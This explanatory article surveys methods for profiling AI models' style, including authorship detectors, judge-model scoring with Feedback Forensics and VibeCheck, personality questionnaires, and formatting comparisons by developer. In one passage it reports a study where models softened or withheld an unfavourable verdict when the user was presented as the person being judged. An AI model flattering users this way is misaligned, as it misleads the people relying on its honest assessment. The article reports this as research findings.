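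The most recent test needs no trained classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a chat model one text and asked which model wrote it, without a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for only 20% of the rest. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 was right for almost 100% of the first group and 35% of the second.

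Fable 5.2 identified the exact model version for only one of 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer. Classifiers trained to identify models also have trouble telling related ones apart. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 80.4% for the model family and 49.6% for the individual model.

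A detector's errors may show where a model's style came from. Three of the detectors that Desai and colleagues tested attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and such training can pass on a style. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of one model, each on a different model's answers, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. These misattributions alone don't prove copying, however, because a detector may name a familiar model when it doesn't recognise a text.

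Desai and colleagues also asked the detectors to explain their answers. The cues included spaces around dashes for Claude, curly quotation marks and no comma before the final "and" in a list for GPT, and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks for Gemini. A program could check all of these, although the explanations may not be what led a detector to its answer. Small differences can still allow near-perfect identification, because a consistent habit such as putting spaces around dashes can help identify a model even though most readers would never notice it.

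### What counting misses

Counting phrases from a list of stock compliments catches "Great question!" but misses "I'd have been proud to write this", which is much stronger praise. Adding that sentence to the list would hardly help, since a model can praise each piece of writing in different words. Developers who filter stock phrases out of the training data may make the count more misleading, because it falls even if the model keeps praising everything.

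Counts also don't measure whether a feature suits the occasion. An exclamation mark adds one to the total whether the reply is about a new baby, where it fits, or a funeral, where it grates. Similarly, three headings help in a guide to filing taxes but look absurd in a condolence message.

Word lists for emotional traits don't always measure the trait they are named for. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) used a combined list of hedging and empathetic words to compare people with a Llama model as leaders of design meetings. The people scored higher, but 116 of their 119 matches were hedges and only three were empathetic words, compared with 30 for Llama. The paper therefore treats the result as a difference in hedging.

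Word counts can't measure sincerity. The closest thing to a test for a chat model is whether it gives users the same opinion of them that it would give someone else. Li and colleagues gave seven models Reddit posts in which people described their own behaviour in a conflict. They first asked for an opinion of "the narrator", then sent the same post as if the user had written it. In one example, a juror had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. The model called the narrator's actions highly unethical, but when the user was presented as the juror, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

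A hedge counter would record the one "might" in that reply but would not detect the missing verdict. In cases where the models had judged a post's narrator to be in the wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld that judgement from the user 27.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 46.3% of the time.

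## Scoring tone with a judge model and checking the scores

A judge model can often detect praise that a list of stock compliments would miss, and tell a kind correction from a cold one. However, its scores are harder to check than a word count, and two judge models may apply a label such as "casual" differently, so the scores need testing before anyone relies on them.

### How the judge compares two answers

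*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis et al., first posted in September 2025 and since revised) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge. The judge receives each pair of answers, one from the model under study and one from GPT-4o, with a list of rules, one per trait, such as "is more polite". For each rule it outputs "A", "B", "both" or "none".

Suppose someone in Britain has just failed a driving test and asks when they can try again. Answer A is "You have to wait at least ten working days." Answer B is "Sorry to hear that! You have to wait at least ten working days." The judge should pick A as more concise and B as more empathetic. For "uses more mathematical symbols", it should reply "none".

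The instructions let the judge choose "both" only for all-or-nothing traits that the two answers share, and "none" only when a trait doesn't apply. Otherwise the judge has to pick one of the two answers, however small the difference. This probably helps explain why nearly every pair in the public collections differs in verbosity, since even a 101-word answer is longer than a 100-word one.

Judge models can favour an answer because of its position, so the toolkit shuffles the order of the answers. If the judge favours the first answer, each model then benefits about equally often, so the bias adds noise to the scores but shouldn't favour either model.

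Findeis and colleagues drew their 40 traits from earlier research, online discussions and automatic searches for differences between models. Ten models produced 4,971 usable comparisons with GPT-4o, so scoring every trait took almost 200,000 judgements. Having the judge consider several traits at once saves money, and all the new judgements in the current version of the paper cost less than $150. But a judge that has just rated an answer as friendlier might be more likely to rate it as more empathetic too. Rejudging a sample of pairs one trait at a time would show whether this happens.

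### From choices to a strength score

Suppose a researcher compares a target model with the reference model on 500 prompts. For the trait "has a friendlier tone", the judge picks the target's answer in 300 pairs and the reference model's in 100. In the other 100 pairs it picks neither. The calculation has four steps:

- Relevance = pairs with a winner ÷ all pairs = 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8
- Agreement = target's wins ÷ pairs with a winner = 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75
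- Kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- Strength = kappa × relevance = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of how much two annotators agree beyond chance. Here one annotator is the judge, and the other is a rule that always picks the target model's answer. If the judge agrees with that rule more than half the time, the target shows the trait more often than the reference model.

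There is a shorter way to the same result. If W is the number of wins, L the number of losses and N the number of pairs, kappa equals (W − L) ÷ (W + L) and relevance equals (W + L) ÷ N. Multiplying them cancels W + L:

Strength = (W − L) ÷ N = (300 − 100) ÷ 500 = 0.40

A strength of 0.40 means that the target's wins exceed its losses by 40 in every 100 pairs. Over 500 pairs, it would score 0.40 with 350 wins and 150 losses, or with 200 wins, no losses and 300 pairs without a winner. These are quite different results, so a profile should give relevance as well as strength.

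#### Why chance is fixed at 0.5

Kappa usually estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks the first or second answer. This method fails here because the stored data always list the target's answer first, so the rule "pick the target" looks like a habit of picking the first answer. In the example, the usual estimate of chance agreement would be 0.75, the same as the actual agreement, so kappa would be zero.

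Findeis and colleagues tried the usual version and got zero or an undefined result for all 400 combinations of ten models and 40 traits. The judge receives the answers in shuffled order, with no indication of which is the target's, so 0.5 is the right figure for chance.

#### Why relevance is part of the score

Findeis and colleagues also use these formulas to compare the judge's choices with the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors. In 10,000 comparisons, the judge rated one answer more offensive than the other only 70 times. Voters mostly preferred the more offensive answer in those cases, which gives offensiveness a kappa of 0.74, the highest of any trait. Its strength is 0.005, however, compared with 0.17 for structured formatting, which differed in 7,082 comparisons.

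#### The margin of error

Findeis and colleagues estimate the margin of error by drawing a new set of pairs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculating strength. They do this 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval, which would run from about 0.33 to 0.47 in the friendliness example. They also use a stricter threshold for statistical significance than usual, because testing 40 traits makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance.

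The interval reflects only the uncertainty from which prompts were sampled. If the judge consistently scores exclamation marks as friendliness, adding prompts will narrow the interval without making the score more accurate.

### Two reasons for a score near zero

A score near zero can reflect either a balanced result or a trait that rarely comes up, as these invented results show:

| Trait | Target wins | Reference wins | No winner | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
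|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a friendlier tone | 205 | 195 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Uses more humour | 11 | 1 | 488 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Neither model is friendlier overall, but the target could still be warmer about personal problems and colder about code. Scoring those two groups of prompts separately would show whether it is. The target won 11 of the 12 pairs that weren't tied on humour, so it may well be funnier, but the researcher needs more prompts that invite a joke to confirm this.

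Relevance also limits how far strength can be from zero. If only 12% of pairs differ in casual language, strength can't exceed 0.12, and a strength of 0.11 would mean that the target won nearly every pair that differed. Comparing the strengths of different traits can therefore mislead. A strength of 0.11 for casual language might reflect a far more consistent habit than 0.30 for verbosity, because almost every pair differs in verbosity.

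### Letting a model find the traits

A fixed list can only measure habits that somebody thought to include, and none of the 40 traits would have picked out GPT-5.5's fondness for goblins. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, instead had a language model look for the differences between two models. Their system works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a few prompts at a time with both models' answers and proposes ways in which the answers differ. Each proposal has a low and a high end, such as formal and friendly.
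2. The system keeps the proposals that come up most often.
3. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, compare the answers in a separate set of pairs. They give 1 if the first model is higher on the trait, -1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no clear difference.
4. The system drops a trait if the judges' kappa is below 0.2 or if the trait hardly separates the models.
5. A simple classifier uses the remaining traits to guess which model wrote each answer. GPT-4o then studies the wrong guesses and proposes new traits, and the process repeats.

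Dunlap and colleagues measure how well a trait separates two models by averaging its scores over all pairs. Each score is 1, -1 or 0, so the average is the same as strength: wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs.

*VibeCheck* controls for answer order more strictly than *Feedback Forensics*. Each judge compares every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and a choice that changes with the order counts as no difference. This doubles the number of comparisons but removes unstable choices that shuffling leaves in the data. However, if only one of the two judges finds a difference, its choice is kept.

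Dunlap and colleagues tested the system on Chatbot Arena conversations in which Llama 3 70B was paired with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. The traits the system discovered predicted whether Llama wrote an answer with about 80% accuracy, compared with 72% for ten traits that GPT-4o had listed in advance. The judges agreed fairly well on bold and italics (a kappa of 0.64) and on humour (0.62). Among the ten main traits, they agreed least on personal pronouns (0.32), which a program could have counted instead.

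The system also found most of the differences that 200 people had noticed in an earlier comparison of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. It missed their observation that ChatGPT may make up facts, which is a serious gap in a general evaluation but not in a study of style.

A bigger problem for comparing developers is that another run of *VibeCheck* may find different traits, as Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge. Findeis and colleagues needed three runs to compare three models with GPT-4o. The runs produced 21 traits, but none appeared word for word in more than one run, so the results didn't form a single table.

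Findeis and colleagues then gave both tools the same ten traits and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. This test used about 1,000 MultiPref comparisons to measure which traits expert human raters preferred, rather than how two models differed. The tools' scores had the same direction for eight traits, and politeness scored 0.12 in both. Their scores for length differed, and a word count could have shown which tool was right. *Feedback Forensics* showed a preference for verbose answers (0.23) and against concise ones (-0.25), while *VibeCheck*'s scores for both were close to zero.

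Discovery and fixed lists work best together. A researcher can use *VibeCheck* to look for habits missing from the list, clearly define each useful one, and then score all the models on the same traits. In their tests, Findeis and colleagues used discovery to identify three possible additions to their own list: completeness, technical complexity and level of detail.

### Why personality questionnaires are a poor substitute

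Personality tests are an alternative to a judge model, but even a valid one would leave out much of a style profile. The usual choice is a Big Five questionnaire, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. As Findeis and colleagues point out, such tests don't cover verbosity, formatting or follow-up questions. Several studies from 2026 also give reason to doubt that the tests are valid for language models.

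#### The case against

Good questionnaires include reversed items to catch people who agree with everything. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Models often fail this check. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

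Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much this matters. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five test and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Their method separates a respondent's trait from response bias, the tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. On a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint, F is the average answer to ordinary items and R the average answer to reversed ones:

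- Trait = 3 + (F − R) ÷ 2
- Response bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − 3

An anxious person might average 4 on items like "I worry about things" and 2 on items like "I keep my cool". That gives a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. If a researcher used only items like "I worry about things", the person and the model would look equally neurotic.

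In a group whose members differ mainly in the trait, those with higher average agreement on the ordinary items should have lower average agreement on the reversed ones. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages was -0.82 in people but +0.68 in models, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also agreed more with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, but only 9–16% of the variation between people.

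Meyer and colleagues also found that a researcher could change a model's apparent profile by choosing different items, which is a serious objection to ranking models by questionnaire scores. However, 46 of the 56 models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and five of the 56 gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias was no greater than a typical person's. The 81–90% figure may therefore overstate the problem for the leading chat models, though Meyer and colleagues consider ten models too few for separate conclusions.

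Rewriting the test items for language models solves only part of the problem. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), the study of 244 models mentioned earlier, found that adapted items could describe models acceptably, whereas the original ones did not. But differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five dimensions were so closely correlated (at least 0.92) that they were practically one. A test like that can do little to distinguish Claude from Gemini.

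An earlier paper by the same group, *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), argues that models don't fully meet any of six criteria for human personality, including stability over time and consistency across situations. Personality-test items such as "I leave my belongings around" don't apply to them. But the paper suggests that models may have stable characteristics of their own, and lists stylistic tendencies as one candidate.

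#### The case for adapted tests

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case on the other side. The researchers adapted two Big Five questionnaires for 18 models and ran each test 1,250 times per model with different wording. They checked whether related items gave consistent scores, whether the two questionnaires agreed, and whether the scores matched those from 11 tests of related characteristics. Some models passed under specific prompting conditions, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in December 2025, before the critiques by Meyer and Zierahn appeared.

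These results conflict less than they seem to. Serapio-García and colleagues told the models to answer in character, using 50 short biographies. Consistent scores across these characters are good evidence that a model can play a role coherently. Meyer and colleagues assigned no characters and examined whether the test could tell the models apart. A model could play characters well and still have no measurable default personality.

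Serapio-García also warns, in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable in a questionnaire but behave aggressively when it carries out real tasks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a mismatch between self-description and behaviour even with a questionnaire designed specifically for language models.

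A more favourable study, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), found that repeated tests contain stable information about which model is answering, but it calls the validity of human questionnaires for models provisional. A questionnaire may therefore help identify a model, as spaces around dashes do, without showing how warm or polite its answers are.

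### Checking the judge against people

Findeis and colleagues tested their judge on 101 pairs from the Chatbot Arena data. Two labellers assessed each pair for ten traits without seeing the judge's choices. They decided whether a trait applied and, if so, which answer showed more of it. Both labellers were co-authors, which the team attributed to a lack of resources. The labellers knew what each trait was supposed to mean, so ordinary users might agree with the judge less often.

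When both the judge and the labellers thought a trait applied to a pair, they picked the same answer in 88% of cases, on average across the traits. This choice agreement rose to 95% with multi-vote, in which the judge assesses each pair three times and a choice counts only if it is unanimous. Part of the improvement may come from leaving out harder pairs, because any pair on which the three votes differ counts as having no winner. Multi-vote costs three times as much, so the main study used a single vote, and the 88% figure applies to its published profiles.

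The averages hide large differences between traits. These are the results for five of the ten, using the judge's single vote:

| Trait | People agree on whether it applies | Kappa for that agreement | People pick the same answer | Judge picks the same answer as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 68% | 0.21 | 89% | 95% |
| More structured formatting | 73% | 0.43 | 92% | 89% |
| More confident statements | 79% | 0.10 | 67% | 84% |
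| More factually correct | 90% | 0.61 | 90% | 64% |
| More polite | 78% | 0.09 | 100% | 87% |

The two people often disagreed about whether a trait applied at all. For politeness, they agreed on this 78% of the time, but given how often each said it applied, they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.09. When both thought one answer was more polite, they always picked the same one. People can apparently recognise the politer of two answers but differ on how big the difference has to be before it counts.

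This affects strength directly, because relevance is part of the formula. If the target wins three quarters of the pairs that each judge marks as different in politeness, a judge that marks 60% of all pairs gives it a strength of 0.30, and one that marks 20% gives it 0.10. Both judges rate the target as more polite, but by different margins.

Confidence is even harder to score, because the two labellers picked the same answer only 67% of the time. The judge's 84% agreement with them doesn't prove much, since Findeis and colleagues treated the trait as not applying when the labellers picked opposite answers, so the most disputed pairs didn't count against the judge. On factual correctness, the labellers mostly agreed with each other, but the judge matched them in only 64% of cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. That is another reason to leave this trait out of a style profile.

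#### What an 88% judge does to a score

If the judge's mistakes are random, they make differences between models look smaller. Suppose the true result is 300 wins and 100 losses in 500 pairs, and the judge picks the wrong answer in 12% of the pairs with a winner. It will record about 276 wins and 124 losses, and strength will fall from 0.40 to 0.30. Such mistakes wouldn't turn a true zero into a large score.

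Systematic mistakes by the judge can distort comparisons between models. If the judge tends to mistake length for politeness, a wordy model will look polite however many prompts the researcher uses. Findeis and colleagues found that the judge's choices for factual correctness tended to match its choices for verbosity and structured formatting. They think these connections are often real, but that the judge may exaggerate them. Researchers can test for such a bias by looking only at pairs of responses of similar length, or by removing the markdown and asking the judge about tone again.

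#### Gaps in the human check

The ten traits in the human check don't include friendliness, enthusiasm, empathy, compliments or humour, so many of the most interesting comparisons between developers depend on judge scores that nobody has checked against human labels. The sample is also small for rare traits. The judge agreed perfectly with the labellers about which answer refused a request, but refusals separate only about 7% of pairs in the wider Arena data, which would be roughly seven of the 101 pairs in the sample.

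Findeis and colleagues used the same 101 pairs to choose the judge, which may make the judge look slightly better than it is. GPT-5-mini did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost more. GPT-4o-mini did worse, with an average choice agreement of 88% even with multi-vote. Researchers who switch to a cheaper judge should repeat the check, since the published figures don't apply to a different model.

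### Checking the judge against another judge

A judge model from one of the developers being compared may rate its own family's style higher. To test for this, Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rejudge all 4,971 comparisons. They didn't use an OpenAI model because one answer in every pair came from GPT-4o.

The two judges ranked the ten models in a fairly similar order. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if the orders were identical, had a median of 0.83 across the traits. Random variation in the prompts limits how high this can be, and resampling one judge's own results gave only 0.93. When both judges found a significant difference between a model and GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time.

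That figure excludes cases in which only one judge found a significant difference. If these count as disagreements, the two judges agreed on 78% of the scores for Claude and GPT models and 68% of those for Gemini models.

#### Measuring family bias

One judge may give higher scores to every model, so a difference between the judges isn't enough to show family bias. Findeis and colleagues therefore use the GPT models as a baseline, because neither judge comes from OpenAI. For politeness, the Gemini judge's scores averaged 0.30 higher than the Claude judge's for GPT models, 0.40 higher for Gemini models and 0.12 higher for Claude models. Relative to the baseline, Gemini models scored 0.10 higher with the Gemini judge, and Claude models scored 0.18 higher with the Claude judge.

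Family bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that either judge recognises or favours its own family. The Gemini judge may apply a different standard of politeness, which Gemini models happen to meet. Either way, a model's ranking can depend on the judge. The two judges disagreed about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was more polite than GPT-4o (0.47 from the Gemini judge, -0.22 from the Claude judge).

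Averaged across all the traits, the effect was only 0.025 in favour of Gemini models and 0.016 in favour of Claude models, mainly because positive and negative effects cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the typical effect on a single trait was 0.11 for Gemini models and 0.07 for Claude models, and the largest was 0.54. A difference of 0.1 between two developers on one trait could therefore come entirely from the choice of judge.

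Some of the disagreement between judges is avoidable because a program can count bold and italics. Changing the judge shifted Claude models' scores for this formatting by 0.25 relative to GPT models' scores.

#### When two judges understand a trait differently

The judges' largest disagreement about a GPT model was on "uses more casual language", where GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 with the Gemini judge and 0.63 with the Claude judge. The first score suggests that it is about as casual as GPT-4o, and the second that it is much more casual. Both of these are GPT models, so the disagreement can't come from a judge scoring its own family.

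The judges probably applied different definitions of "casual". Both scored GPT-5.1-Chat's language as less formal than GPT-4o's (-0.39 and -0.67 for "uses more formal language"). The Claude judge seems to count less formal language as more casual, while the Gemini judge may require something more specific, such as slang. This explanation fits the Gemini judge's results on the Arena data, where it found a difference in formal language in 46% of pairs but in casual language in only 12%.

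If so, neither score is simply wrong, and averaging them would give a number with no clear meaning. It is better to define the trait in the judges' instructions, for example as "uses slang, contractions or chatty expressions", and run both judges again. Findeis and colleagues replaced casual language in their main chart with ethical considerations, on which the judges agree more closely.

### Checks before publishing a profile

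- Count anything that a program can count, and use the judge only for the rest.
- Define each trait in the judge's instructions, with an example of an answer that has it and one that doesn't.
- Swap the order of the answers in a sample of pairs and report how often the judge changes its choice.
- Have at least two people from outside the project label about 100 pairs for every trait in the profile, with extra pairs for rare traits. Report how often they agree with each other as well as with the judge.
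- Repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer, ideally one with no model in the comparison. Withdraw any claim whose direction depends on the judge.
- Publish wins, losses and pairs without a winner for each trait, so that readers can tell a balanced result from a lack of evidence.
- Read some of the answers behind every surprising score.

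## Length, bold text, lists and emoji by developer

The November 2026 revision of the paper by Findeis and colleagues has the fullest formatting profiles, covering ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 500 everyday English prompts. In each cell below, the first score comes from the Gemini judge and the second from the Claude judge. A positive score means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o.

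| Model | Bold and italics | Verbosity | Structured formatting | Numbered lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.42 / -0.18 | -0.26 / -0.28 | -0.21 / 0.04 | -0.29 / -0.22 | -0.03 / -0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.24 | -0.22 / -0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 / 0.48 | -0.04 / -0.12 | 0.19 / 0.47 | -0.22 / -0.07 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
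| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.09 / -0.01 | 0.30 / 0.51 | -0.27 / -0.09 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.42 / 0.48 | -0.09 / -0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | -0.50 / -0.64 | -0.85 / -0.85 | -0.63 / -0.64 | -0.41 / -0.50 | -0.03 / -0.04 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | -0.43 / -0.54 | -0.58 / -0.68 | -0.47 / -0.54 | -0.40 / -0.47 | 0.05 / 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.26 | -0.03 / -0.02 |
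| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.12 / 0.23 | -0.02 / -0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

With the Gemini judge, the margin of error is at most about 0.09 in either direction, and about 0.03 for emoji.

### Changes within each family

All three Gemini models score between 0.65 and 0.71 for bold text, whichever judge is used, but their length varies much more. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly less wordy than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored almost the same for bold text, so the bold text isn't just a by-product of long answers.

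Claude went from using less bold text than GPT-4o to using more. Most of the rise came between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, and the small difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 is well within the margin of error. Claude's answers have been about as long as GPT-4o's since Sonnet 4, so length can't explain the bold text here either. Numbered lists didn't follow the same pattern, and Opus 4.7 still uses them less than GPT-4o when Gemini is the judge. The judges' scores conflict on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more or less structure than GPT-4o, so they don't support a conclusion either way.

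OpenAI's chat models reversed direction on bold text between two releases. GPT-5-Chat used bold about as heavily as Gemini by this measure, while GPT-5.1-Chat used much less than GPT-4o. Answers also became shorter. GPT-5.1-Chat's verbosity score of -0.85 means it gave the wordier answer in at most eight pairs out of 100. GPT-5.3-Chat's answers were somewhat longer than GPT-5.1-Chat's but used hardly any more bold text.

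However, OpenAI had used the sparse style before. In the September 2025 scores, its reasoning model GPT-5 already used far less bold text than GPT-4o, though nearly as much structure (-0.12). OpenAI's later chat models use bold text more like GPT-5 than like GPT-5-Chat.

The emoji scores are all close to zero, mainly because emoji are rare in answers to these prompts. The models could still differ when a user writes in a chatty way or asks for a birthday message.

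A smaller run gives some support for the order of the three families. Findeis and colleagues compared three of the models with GPT-4o on 333 prompts each, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-5.3-Chat was again the most concise. Its verbosity score was -0.26, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.42. The scores for bold text, in the same order, were -0.07, 0.11 and 0.28. These values don't belong in the main table because the judge and prompts were different, but the models rank the same way on both traits as they do there.

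Votes from France also suggest that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 formats lightly. Compar:IA, a French government website, collects votes much as Chatbot Arena does. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) ranked 116 models from 137,113 of these votes, then ranked them again after correcting for formatting. The correction lowered the ratings of models that format heavily, and the change in a model's rating correlated almost perfectly with its average amount of formatting (-0.98). GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

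### Mistral, xAI, Meta and the open models

The September 2025 version of the paper by Findeis and colleagues also covers models missing from the newer tables. These scores come from the Gemini judge alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's formatting scores changed little between the two versions, so these scores can be roughly compared with those in the first table.

| Model | Bold and italics | Verbosity | Structured formatting | Numbered lists | Emoji |
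|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.44 | -0.04 | 0.15 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Mistral's model formats about as heavily as Gemini. The French data support this, since Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd after the correction. GPT-oss-120b, a larger relative of the open OpenAI model in the table, fell from 37th to 56th, so not all of OpenAI's models share the sparse style of its recent chat models. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B dropped 22 places, which suggests that it also formats heavily.

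Grok 4 has the highest emoji score in either version. It used more emoji than GPT-4o in about 17 pairs out of 100 and fewer in about one. When the two differed, Grok 4 nearly always used more, but in most pairs they did not differ.

For Meta, the published scores compare two versions of Llama 4 Maverick with each other, not with GPT-4o. The experimental version, which competed on Chatbot Arena, was wordier and used more bold text than the public one in nearly every pair of answers, scoring 0.97 for verbosity and 0.96 for bold text. Anyone who chose the public model because of the experimental version's votes would have got much shorter, plainer answers than the voters saw.

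Each model's formatting is also fairly consistent from one answer to the next. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sampled at least 30 answers per prompt from each of 18 models, after removing formatting instructions from the prompts. In 8% of pairs of answers from the same model, one answer had headings and the other didn't, compared with 40% of pairs from different models. The figures were 7% and 24% for bold or italics, and 7% and 16% for lists. Most of the 18 were open models or small commercial ones, so the percentages may not hold for the leading chat models.

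### Word counts and the newest models

A verbosity score doesn't show how many extra words a user gets, and the studies that do report lengths used quite specialised tasks. Their results for Grok 4 also conflict. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), which covers 28 topics, Grok 4 gave the shortest answers of any model when there was no word limit, averaging 181 words, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave the longest, averaging 441. Grok 4 was therefore briefer than GPT-4o, which was also in that study, but it was wordier than GPT-4o on the everyday prompts.

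The ranking by reply length changes again in mental-health conversations. In *VERA-MH* (2026), where a language model played the user, Grok 4's average reply was about a third longer than GPT-4o's. Claude Opus 4.6's replies were about a third shorter than GPT-4o's and half as long as those of Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2. On everyday prompts, by contrast, Opus 4.7 was about as wordy as GPT-4o. Claude may keep its replies short when someone is distressed, but the difference could also come from the model version or the long conversations.

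The most recent length data come from *MA-Bench* (2026), an October test in which models write long operational plans. Most runs had a limit of 3,000 words.

| Model | Average words | Plans over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
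| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |

Fable 5.1's average looks low given how often it exceeded the limit, probably because the average includes nine refusals. The table mostly measures how well each model kept to the limit. With no limit, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words, three times its average in the table, so its shorter responses there aren't evidence that it is concise by default.

*MA-Bench* also ran some models at several effort settings. Raising the setting from low to high lengthened Claude Sonnet 5's plans by 47%, from 1,584 to 2,321 words, but GPT-6 Astra's by only 5%. The choice of setting could therefore change which developer's model writes more.

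As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published scores by model for bold text, headings, lists or emoji in the everyday answers of the GPT-6 series, the Claude 5 series, Gemini 4, Meta's Muse models, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max. The study by Qiu and colleagues includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its results are averages over all the models. OpenAI's style changed sharply between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat, so GPT-6.2 Astra may not format its answers like GPT-5.3-Chat.

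### When formatting helps the reader

A numbered list can help a cook keep their place in a six-step recipe. Headings and bold text only clutter a two-sentence answer, because it is too short to need navigating. The French votes partly support this common-sense view.

Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening prompts by task and estimated how the odds of winning a vote changed with each kind of formatting. The figures below are for a difference of one standard deviation between the two answers, after accounting for which models wrote them and for the other kinds of formatting. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

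| Task | Bold text | Headings | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | +38.9%* | -0.7% | -1.6% | -0.2% |
| Summaries | +34.7%* | +10.2% | +2.0% | +5.7% |
| Code | +28.1%* | +6.3% | +2.5% | +0.6% |
| Explanations | +26.7%* | +7.3%* | +14.4%* | +0.9% |
| Ideas | +19.1%* | +13.3%* | +3.2% | -2.1% |
| Writing | +15.1%* | +9.6%* | +3.8% | +11.5%* |
| Translation | -11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% | +5.5% |

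Raising the odds by 38.9% turns an even contest into a 58% chance of winning. Bold text is associated with more votes in most tasks, but not in translation, where readers usually want only the translated text. Lists are clearly associated with votes only in explanations. Emoji are clearly associated with votes in writing tasks and in requests for a list or table (+13.1%, not shown in the table above). The categories are rough because the researchers sorted prompts by keywords, and about a third fitted none of the named tasks.

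The link with bold text was also much weaker in longer conversations, falling from +30.1% when people voted after one message to +7.4% when they voted after two or more. People who have asked a follow-up question may be reading more closely and need less help finding the main points. But they chose to continue, so they may also differ from the other voters in what they asked or how satisfied they were.

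Votes record which answer people liked, and people can like an answer without understanding it. A voter may prefer bold text because it makes the main point easy to find or because it makes the answer look thorough. A model that uses more bold may also write clearer explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that separating these possibilities would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Such an experiment could also time readers as they look for a fact and test what they remember. Those results would be much better evidence than votes of whether the formatting helps readers.

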